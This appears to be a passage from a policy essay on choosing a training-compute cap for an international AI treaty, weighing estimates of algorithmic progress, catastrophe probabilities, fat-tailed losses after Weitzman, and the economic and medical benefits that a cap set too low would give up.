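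Suppose the danger point is 10^26 FLOP when an agreement starts and the cap is 10^24. The cap becomes too high after about 4.2 years at the slowest of these rates and after about 1.1 years at the fastest. Some of the safety margin may also disappear before the agreement starts. MIRI imagines its treaty taking effect one to two years after publication. Over two years, the danger point would fall ninefold at the slowest rate and 3,600-fold at the fastest.

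The 60-fold figure deserves the least weight. The estimates behind it range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year at individual capability levels. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic called the method unreliable because of this spread and added that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But the critic also thought threefold a year was too low. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the critic predicted that about 3 × 10^23 would be enough to match its score a year later. If so, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that ruled out the original training run would allow developers to match its score a year later.

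Other estimates are mostly lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this type of estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a best guess of about tenfold, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Tenfold seems a reasonable planning figure, since the threefold estimates leave out post-training or measure something other than training. At that rate, the safety margin shrinks by a factor of ten every year.

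A cap might become outdated more slowly than that, because some improvements help only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a total gain of only about eightfold in very small models, and attributed 72% of the gain at the scale of 2023 models to a single change, the switch to the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate if training compute stops growing. It also suggests that researchers might develop methods suited to small runs under a lasting limit, so the parties can't count on stagnation.

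In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits they estimated from older models also held for newer ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A cap could therefore keep limiting most abilities while becoming too loose for the ability that matters.

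### Capability that a training cap may not count

Developers can also add capability after the main phase of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of benchmarks. Companies publish so little about their post-training compute that Epoch AI considers it impossible to work out a reliable trend.

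Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, creates a similar gap. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. If a treaty counts only the small model's training, it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Under a cap, developers could still distill powerful models that predate the agreement, but they would have no newer, stronger ones to distill.

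Computation at the time of use is harder to cover. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and longer reasoning can improve their answers without further training. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved somewhat faster after September 2024 than the earlier trend predicted, probably because reasoning models became more common.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten. If the reverse also holds, a user who uses ten times as much compute on each answer could get results from a model at the cap that would otherwise need a training run 10 to 100 times larger. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of such computation might need large clusters that inspectors already watch, which would limit this risk.

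A treaty can count post-training and distillation towards the cap. The parties need either a separate limit on computation at the time of use or a lower cap that allows for it.

### Catastrophe probabilities and what they measure

The calculation requires the probability of an irreversible catastrophe before the next revision, given that the cap is above the danger point. No one has published an estimate of exactly that probability.

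In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The 38% is a share of respondents, though it is often mistaken for a probability. Scher and colleagues, who cite the survey, also report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and that Amodei put it at 10–25%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that median forecasts for extinction itself are often around 5%. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe for a race to superintelligence, based on several surveys.

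Forecasters with good track records have given much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which the median superforecaster, someone who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the risk from a full-speed "takeoff" at 75%, where a takeoff is an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats the figure as a judgement from a worked example rather than a measurement, and also runs his model with 25%. In the same example, the risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. The group prefers an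 agreement between the United States and China to avoid a race and later pause. Even under that plan, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

These people disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions. The superforecasters estimated extinction alone, and their figure includes futures in which nobody ever builds a dangerous system. The 75% figure is conditional on companies building such a system at full speed, and Gan applies it to any catastrophic failure or loss of control. Those who study AI risk full time were also presumably more worried than most when they started.

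An overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe includes futures in which nobody trains a dangerous system. The probability distribution for the danger point already accounts for those futures, so putting the overall estimate directly into the calculation would count them twice. If someone sees a 5% chance of catastrophe overall and a 50% chance that anybody trains a dangerous system, the chance of catastrophe given such a system is 10%. That 10% covers use, escape and failed containment.

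The best cap can change by several factors of ten depending on the assumed probability of catastrophe. This example uses the invented distribution from the previous section, centred on 10^27 FLOP, and assumes that the loss ratio would be 100 if catastrophe were certain. If a cap above the danger point has a 75% chance of leading to catastrophe, the best cap is about 10^23.3 FLOP. At 15% it is about 10^24.5 FLOP, and at 1% it is about 10^28.5 FLOP, which is above every level proposed so far.

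### The argument from fog

MIRI's comparison with a driver in fog offers a way to choose without settling these numbers. It works if there is a cliff within reach, the driver can't see it in time, going over is final, and braking does much less harm than going over. Barnett argues that the second condition holds for AI because nobody can reliably measure whether a model could set off catastrophic AI development, so governments might learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return.

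But under the critical-fractile rule, uncertainty lowers the best cap only when setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low, so the case for a lower cap is only as strong as the estimate of that difference.

Stopping also sacrifices more in AI than on a road, where a careful driver loses a few minutes. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would give up a huge amount of value. The comparison also doesn't establish how low the cap should be. It favours 10^24 FLOP over 10^27, but it favours 10^22 over 10^24 for the same reason. To settle on any cap above zero, the parties still have to calculate what they would lose with each further reduction.

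Sceptics can also point out that developers have already passed levels at which people urged them to stop. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Roussel and colleagues report that it had over 30,000 signatories. Developers have since trained many such models without an irreversible catastrophe.

This record should count against anyone who predicted disaster at those levels. It is weaker evidence against the fog argument, which doesn't depend on a prediction of the level at which disaster would occur.

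A record of safe training runs doesn't necessarily make the next increase in compute safer. In the invented distribution, with methods held fixed, a developer who has safely reached 10^25 FLOP faces an 18% chance that the danger point lies between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If that step also goes well, the risk in going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP is 33%. Anyone who cites the record as a reason to raise the cap therefore has to explain why the risk should fall with each safe step.

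## Handling catastrophe losses with no clear upper bound

Under the fixed-loss rule, the best cap falls as the loss from catastrophe, L, rises. If nobody can say how large L might be, anyone can justify a lower cap by assuming a larger loss, and the safest cap may seem to be zero.

Under the invented distribution from the earlier examples, a normal curve centred on 10^27 FLOP, the best cap is 10^22 FLOP if the loss ratio is a thousand, 10^19.5 if it is a million, and 10^17.7 if it is a billion. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, one of 10^19.5 costs about thirty dollars, so a cap at that level would forbid almost all training.

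Economists have argued about a similar problem in climate policy since 2009. Their debate shows which assumptions lead to such extreme answers.

### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution describes rare, extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probability falls so fast as losses grow that the largest losses hardly affect the average. In a fat tail, probability falls slowly, and the largest losses can account for most of the average.

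Suppose two models of a disaster both give a 1% chance of a loss above $10 billion. In the thin-tailed model, every extra $5 billion makes the loss ten times less likely. In the fat-tailed model, which follows a power law, a loss has to be ten times larger to be ten times less likely.

| Loss greater than | Thin-tailed model | Power-law model |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
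| $100 billion | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 10,000 |

An analyst using the thin-tailed model can ignore losses above $100 billion. In the power-law model, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add about $230 million to the expected loss. Losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion add the same amount, as does each further tenfold range. The expected loss is therefore infinite unless something limits the size of the disaster.

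Some fat tails still give a finite expected loss. If the probability fell a hundredfold each time the loss grew tenfold, each tenfold range of losses would add a tenth as much to the expected loss as the range before it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people have to learn about catastrophes from limited experience. He called his main result the dismal theorem.

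His model compares consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now, after any damage from climate change. Today's consumption is 1, future consumption is C, and Y is the natural logarithm of C. Utility, which measures how well off people are, is

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman treats 2 as a plausible value, which makes utility −1/C. It is −1 at today's consumption and −100 if consumption falls to a hundredth of that, and it has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero.

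One more unit of future consumption is worth more the poorer people turn out to be. The amount of present consumption that society would give up to secure it is

β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β discounts the future and E means the expected value. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite: β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But nobody knows s, the scale parameter that determines how widely outcomes spread, so people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. To predict the future, they must average over all the values of s that fit the evidence, including some large ones. Averaging normal curves with different spreads doesn't give another normal curve. Under Weitzman's assumptions, it gives a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal curve in the middle but has power-law tails. More observations thin these tails but never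 remove them, because a finite record contains few extreme events.

Combining these tails with the utility function makes the expected value of e^(−ηY) infinite. As Y falls, its probability shrinks only as a power of its magnitude, while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially. This implies that society should be willing to give up any amount today for one extra unit in the future.

Weitzman knew that no society could act on an infinite number, so he made the result finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which society dies. That minimum depends on a parameter, λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to lower its risk of destruction. This parameter resembles the "value of a statistical life" that governments use to assess safety rules. He proved that, for any fixed amount of evidence, the value of future consumption rises without limit as λ rises.

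In Weitzman's numerical example, λ is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, η is 2, and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%. Society would then pay about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 times yearly consumption per person and 98% if it is 10,000 times. He thought 100 was about right for an individual life and that the figure for a whole civilisation was presumably much higher, but he had no way to measure it.

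Weitzman wanted analysts to judge case by case how far evidence and prior knowledge thin the tail. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on prevention. His short list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems", though his intuition was that climate change was the more critical danger. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details (Weitzman 2011).

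### The replies to Weitzman

The theorem holds only if utility falls without limit and the probability of disaster falls slowly enough. Nordhaus (2010) questioned both conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

Nordhaus illustrated the problem with Weitzman's utility function by imagining an asteroid that might destroy all consumption and that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under that function, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when prevention is ruinously expensive, so he preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

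If severe falls in consumption follow a power law with exponent k, the expected value is infinite only when η is at least 1 + k. Using 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated k at about 4.2 for economic disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. Even the lower figure requires η to be at least about 3.4, well above the usual value of 2.

This evidence is weaker for extinction than for economic collapse. All the countries in his data survived, and the rest of the world could trade with them and send aid. The data also couldn't include a global catastrophe that ended record-keeping.

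*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, by Pindyck, also rejected the assumption that marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a limit, the expected value was finite even with a fat tail. Depending on the limit and the other assumptions, a thin-tailed distribution could justify spending more on prevention than a fat-tailed one, so a fat tail doesn't automatically call for a stricter policy.

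In 2013, the economist Antony Millner found the objection to unlimited utility convincing but pointed out that it raises the question of how a society should value a catastrophe. Weitzman had already accepted that analysts can easily replace infinity with a finite number, but warned that the answer would then depend on a limit that nobody understands well. In his own example, the payment varies from 33% to 98% depending on the choice of λ.

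### What changes with a compute cap

The scale parameter in the cap model is the standard deviation of the danger point. The earlier examples set it at 1.5 factors of ten, but nobody has measured it. Suppose the parties estimate it from so little evidence that their beliefs about the danger point follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same centre and scale but very fat tails.

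| Loss ratio (L/a) | Best cap with a normal distribution | Best cap with a fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^23.2 FLOP | 10^21.8 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 10^22.0 FLOP | 10^17.0 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 10^19.5 FLOP | no training at all |

The last entry is absurd, and it arises because the distribution gives some probability to danger points below a single FLOP. The parties can rule those out, much as Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C.

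For a cap, the parties could start from the dozens of past training runs above 10^24 FLOP, none of which has caused an irreversible catastrophe. If methods improve tenfold a year and the cap has to last three years, a 10^21 FLOP run at the end of that period would match a 10^24 FLOP run today. Parties that rule out danger points below 10^21 FLOP will never want a cap below that level, however large L is, because lowering it further would not prevent any more catastrophes.

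This argument's weak point is its assumed rate of progress. At 60-fold a year, the highest published estimate, the floor would be about 10^18.7 FLOP, and new uses for existing models could lower it further. Still, it is better to base the floor on stated assumptions than on the shape of an invented curve.

### Whether extinction is an unlimited loss

The loss from extinction is finite if we count only the people who would die, as in the earlier figure of $8 quadrillion. It is vastly larger if we also count people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

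In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, and support about ten billion people around each of its ten trillion stars. Every second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

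Bostrom concluded from these numbers that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should prioritise reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

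By that standard, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in a billion. If setting the cap a factor of ten too low delayed the future by a year, the loss ratio would be about a billion, which gives the cap of 10^17.7 FLOP in the thin-tailed example.

Someone who counts only people alive today gets a different answer, because delay may deprive those people of benefits they would have lived to enjoy. Even with Bostrom's values, the argument for such a low cap is incomplete, because he defines existential risk to include anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. On his view, a cap that held back technology forever could therefore be as bad as extinction.

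Scher and colleagues intend their cap to be temporary, but either leading government could keep it in place after it had served its purpose. If permanent stagnation and extinction are equally bad, how bad they are doesn't affect the choice of cap, and the parties should pick the one that minimizes their combined probability.

In the normal example, lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP reduces the probability that it is too high from 2.3% to 0.04%. If exceeding the danger point always leads to catastrophe, the lower cap avoids about 2.2 percentage points of risk. But the lower cap would be the worse choice for someone with Bostrom's values if it added three percentage points to the risk of permanent stagnation. There is no good estimate of that risk, which presumably depends more on how easily the parties can later raise the cap than on where they first set it.

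### The risk that a lower cap removes

A cap is worth lowering only if the lower level removes enough risk to outweigh the benefits given up. A large total risk does not by itself justify a lower cap. Nordhaus made this point about Weitzman's theorem, which includes no policy. If the worst asteroids cannot be stopped, for example, they may account for most of humanity's expected loss without affecting how much it should spend on asteroid defence.

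For example, with the normal distribution and a loss ratio of 1,000, lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP avoids an expected loss of about 22a and gives up benefits worth about 2a. Lowering it further to 10^20 gives up another 2a but avoids only 0.4a of expected loss, because little risk remains.

Even a cap near zero would leave some dangers in place, including powerful older models, secret training, nuclear war and pandemics. Any that are the same at every cap level cancel out of the comparison.

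Lowering the cap may increase some risks, for instance if a very strict limit drives countries out of the agreement. Suppose this adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at 10^24 FLOP, and that the added risk doubles each time the cap falls tenfold. When this is added to the risk that the cap is too high, the total chance of catastrophe is about 2.4% at 10^24 FLOP, 0.6% at 10^23, 0.4% at 10^22 and 0.8% at 10^21. It is lowest at about 10^22.5.

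If the loss were infinite in this example, the benefits would be irrelevant and the parties would minimise the chance of catastrophe by setting the cap at 10^22.5 FLOP. They would not set it at zero, because lower caps would be more dangerous. The doubling is invented, but any risk that grows quickly enough as the cap falls would also keep the best cap above zero.

### Fanaticism

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss can outweigh any ordinary consideration. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows why many people find this view unacceptable. A regulator who held it would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone could win an argument by describing a bigger catastrophe.

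The view has defenders, including the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who has argued that rejecting it leads to conclusions that are at least as strange. One such argument starts with a 10% chance of losing a million lives. A 9.9% chance of losing a billion seems worse, and a 9.8% chance of losing a trillion seems worse still. If this continues in small enough steps, a minuscule chance of an enormous loss ends up worse than the original risk. To avoid that result, we have to say that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in deaths, or that "worse than" does not carry over from one step to the next.

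We could treat very small probabilities as zero. Weitzman, writing about climate policy, objected that the cutoff is arbitrary and that a small, imprecise probability is still greater than zero. Many separate risks below the cutoff could also add up to a substantial one.

Most of the debate about AI doesn't depend on fanaticism. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction isn't tiny in this sense, since people buy insurance against less likely events. The problem appears at very low caps. In the example with a normal distribution, the probability that the cap is too high is 2.3% at 10^24 FLOP but about 3 in 10 million at 10^19.5. The available evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 3 in 10 million from 3 in a billion, and the fat-tailed distribution gives 0.8% for the same cap. If the case for a lower cap depends on such figures, the parties have good reason to distrust it.

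### When a regulator overstates the danger

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator overestimates the probability or severity of an AI catastrophe. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each one is. The United States already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

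In the model, the regulator combines the estimates from successive rounds and prohibits or delays AI if the expected loss passes a threshold. One badly inflated estimate can push the combined figure over the threshold, and this is more likely early on, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. An estimate that is 100 units too high raises the average of five estimates by 20 units but the average of fifty by only 2. An analyst who never considered the scenario behind the inflated estimate would avoid the mistake but would also miss real dangers.

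Carpenter and colleagues then consider underwriters who become more sceptical as the imagined disaster grows. These underwriters can correct for an alarming scenario by giving it a very low probability, which is why the proposal keeps them separate from the writers. Carpenter and colleagues assume this scepticism without showing that real underwriters would have it, and they call their analysis of overstatement "a first cut". They also assume that the average loss is finite and, in effect, that the tail is not fat. The proposal may therefore help with ordinary exaggeration, but it does not solve Weitzman's problem.

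The fixed-loss model gives a rough idea of how much overstating L adds to the expected loss. Suppose the true loss ratio is 100, so that the best cap in the normal example is 10^23.2 FLOP. A regulator who overstates L tenfold sets the cap at 10^22 and adds about 0.7a to the expected loss. A regulator who understates L tenfold sets it at 10^24.8 and adds about 5a, roughly seven times as much. Overstating the probability that a dangerous model leads to catastrophe has the same effect as overstating L.

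Moderately overstating L is therefore the less harmful mistake here, but extreme overstatement still does harm. If the regulator overstates L by a factor of 10,000, the cap falls to 10^19.5 FLOP and the extra expected loss is about 3a. That loss would be larger if each tenfold reduction sacrificed more benefit when the cap was already very low, or if a very low cap created risks of its own.

### Ways to choose without an exact loss

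The parties can set an upper limit on L and publish it. They might count only people alive today, or add a stated number of future generations. Scientists can calculate the consequences of each choice, but the choice is political, as van Dantzig concluded about the value of lives behind the dikes. The parties should also repeat the calculation with limits ten and a hundred times higher. Nordhaus suggests similarly testing earthquake rules by including ever rarer earthquakes to see whether the recommended distance from the fault stabilizes. If the best cap keeps falling as the limit on L rises, the parties should say that the cap is determined by their choice of limit.

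Another option is to limit the probability of catastrophe and choose the highest cap that meets the limit. The Dutch government did this when it set a maximum yearly chance of dying in a flood. In the normal example, a 1% limit on the chance that the cap is too high gives a cap of 10^23.5 FLOP, and a 0.1% limit gives 10^22.4. The parties don't have to state a value for the loss from extinction, although any limit implies one. The method is still sensitive to the tail of the distribution. With the fat-tailed distribution, the same limits give caps of 10^20.2 and 10^11.7 FLOP. A probability limit is useful only if the parties have agreed on the lowest danger point they consider credible.

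Analysts can also report the two losses side by side and leave the comparison to whoever has the authority to make it. In the normal example, raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP increases the probability that it is too high from 2.3% to 9.1% and reduces the average amount by which it is too low from 3.0 to 2.1 factors of ten. Negotiators can debate whether that trade-off is worthwhile without agreeing on the value of future generations.

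Some caps can be ruled out without settling that debate. If very strict limits drive countries away, as in the earlier example, a cap of 10^21 FLOP gives up more benefits than a cap of 10^22.5 FLOP and makes catastrophe more likely, so it is worse for any value of L.

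## Estimating the benefits given up if the cap is too low

The loss ratio compares the loss from catastrophe with *a*, the benefit given up for each factor of ten by which the cap is too low. To find *a*, the parties have to estimate what larger training runs would have added to the AI that people would have had anyway.

### What people keep under a cap

A training cap can leave existing models in use, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. Hospitals and firms that haven't adopted these models could still do so, and the treaty's exceptions leave room for new specialised systems in fields such as medicine.

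Superintelligence doesn't count towards a, the benefits given up if the cap is too low. Anything that powerful could cause irreversible catastrophe, so even a cap set exactly at the danger point would forbid it. Only safe models whose training compute falls between the cap and the danger point count, and only until the parties correct the cap. If the cap delays a safe medical model by two years, the loss is two years of its benefits.

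The rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough way to convert FLOP into years of delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a cap set ten times below the danger point delays developers by about a year, after which they can match the forbidden model within the cap. If it falls threefold a year, the delay is about two years. The delay could be much longer if the treaty's limits on research succeed in slowing algorithmic progress.

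A delay gives up less benefit if people are still far from making full use of existing AI capabilities. There is little direct evidence on this. A columnist at Semafor argues that current capabilities would support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, but he gives no data. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, also expect "huge value" from spreading existing capabilities more widely.

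Economic history offers some indirect support. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to "weak links", the slow steps in a process that hold back the fast ones. If hospitals, regulators or factories are the slow step, a better model adds little until that step speeds up.

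### Putting numbers on a year's delay

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey from June and July 2026 that comes closest to measuring the medical benefits. Experts forecast what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

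Suppose a cap delayed the extra progress by one year and nobody made up the time. Each year, people would miss that year's new improvement, and by 2050 these losses would add up to the whole gap between the two forecasts, about 1.15 million deaths. At the earlier example's $1 million per life, the loss would be a little over $1 trillion, spread over more than two decades.

The same experts expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. If that ten-year difference built up steadily, a year's delay would reduce life expectancy by about seven weeks.

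These figures probably overstate the benefits lost under a cap. The slow scenario is not a world with a cap, and many forecasters thought that poverty and weak health systems, rather than a lack of new treatments, keep deaths from the three diseases high. But the figures also leave out cancer, heart disease and all the other diseases that better research might cure.

Economic growth has a larger effect on the total. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but growth of only 2.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists thought the most likely scenario for 2030 included semi-autonomous AI laboratories and AI that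 can do five-day coding tasks. Since advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year, these respondents seem to expect AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

Other estimates are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects that if AI progresses rapidly, advanced economies will grow by 5% in 2050, about three points above the recent trend. RAND estimates that growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average in a world where AI can replace people entirely than in one where it only assists them, and the median difference is 2.6. RAND treats this as an upper bound because the estimate assumes safe and successful AI that nobody has yet built. It is an even looser bound on the benefits lost to a cap that is too low, since some of those systems would lie above the danger point.

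If extra growth arrives a year late, output is lower by roughly that year's extra growth for as long as the delay lasts. With world output at about $100 trillion, the loss is $500 billion a year if the extra growth is half a percentage point and $3 trillion a year if it is three points.

GDP leaves out much of what people gain from cheap or free services. Economists estimate this gain by asking how much people would have to be paid to give up a service. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the average for American chatbot users at about $450 a month in 2026 and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. The difference is $12,600 a year per user, or about $3,000 for each year of progress. At that rate, a year's delay would deprive 100 million users of benefits worth about $300 billion. Some of the increase would happen even under a cap, as people found more uses for the models they had.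 A minority of heavy users accounts for much of the average.

Forecasters in the survey expect average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to be about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 however fast AI advances. Someone who cared only about that score would set *a* close to zero. But the score barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, so it may miss much that matters to people.

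### How much growth could survive a slowdown

The most optimistic account of a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A. It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year.

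The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) where this growth comes from. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in the early 2030s, then pause for about ten years at the level of the best human experts. Millions to billions of these AIs work in guarded data centres. A yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Alexander contrasts a cancer cure by 2035 with the 2050 date he imagines an opponent of slowing down might hope for.

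Plan A gives little support to a strict, fixed cap. Its growth figures depend on much more capable models that developers train after the agreement starts, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP might well forbid training them. Some of these models would probably be above the danger point, since the plan relies on guards and monitoring to contain them. The growth figures also depend on very fast physical expansion. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that machines able to build more machines would sharply raise growth, but that automating research alone might not.

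Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the authors overly optimistic but thinks the plan would hold up even if the economic effects were much smaller. Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is only on course to produce a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

He also concedes much to critics of slowing down. He thinks holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, leading to avoidable poverty and death. A long delay would also leave people exposed for longer to pandemics and nuclear war, risks that better AI might have reduced.

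Fist and Khan's group at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a more moderate version of this case. It says that nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly, because advanced AI could speed up growth and lead to new cures. Fist and Khan add abundant robotic labour to these possible benefits. They support slowing automated AI research if it crosses a carefully chosen danger threshold, and would then move computing power to applications and safety work. A training cap could allow the same shift, because chips freed from large training runs can serve more users of existing models. The group does not quantify the benefits.

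The next table shows how much the growth estimate matters. It uses the invented distribution centred on 10^27 FLOP and a one-year cap. Extinction again counts as a loss of $8 quadrillion, and a cap above the danger point has a 15% chance of causing it. I left out consumer value and deaths, so *a* is somewhat too small in the first two rows.

| What the forbidden models would add | Cost of a year's delay (a) | Loss ratio, after the 15% adjustment | Best cap |
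|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point of growth | $0.5 trillion | 2,400 | 10^21.6 FLOP |
| Three points of growth | $3 trillion | 400 | 10^22.4 FLOP |
| A doubling of the economy | $100 trillion | 12 | 10^24.7 FLOP |

Someone who expects AI to double the economy each year should therefore accept a cap more than a thousand times higher than someone who expects half a percentage point of growth. But people in that richer world would also have far more to lose in a catastrophe. If the value placed on each life rises with wealth, L rises with a, and the best cap rises less than it does in the table.

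### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates the loss from delay in years of life. He asks when to launch superintelligence, so his results bear more on how long to keep a cap than on where to set it. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough.

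His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

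(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if each of those years were also twice as good.

A more realistic version lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. The yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best delay is

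t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that is negative. If people care less about years further in the future, their yearly discount rate is added to m₀ + r. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a few cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | If risk starts at 50% | If risk starts at 50%, with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 29 years |
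| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The longest delays are warranted when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Discounting future years lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of living for centuries, but it can shorten the delay if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

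In the model, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year would then cut that chance by only about two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects moderate progress before superintelligence is possible, then rapid progress for a few months once researchers can study the actual system, then slower progress, with a further slowdown after a year or so. The best plan is therefore often to reach the capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, speeding up development is worthwhile because the pause, when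 safety work progresses faster, starts sooner.

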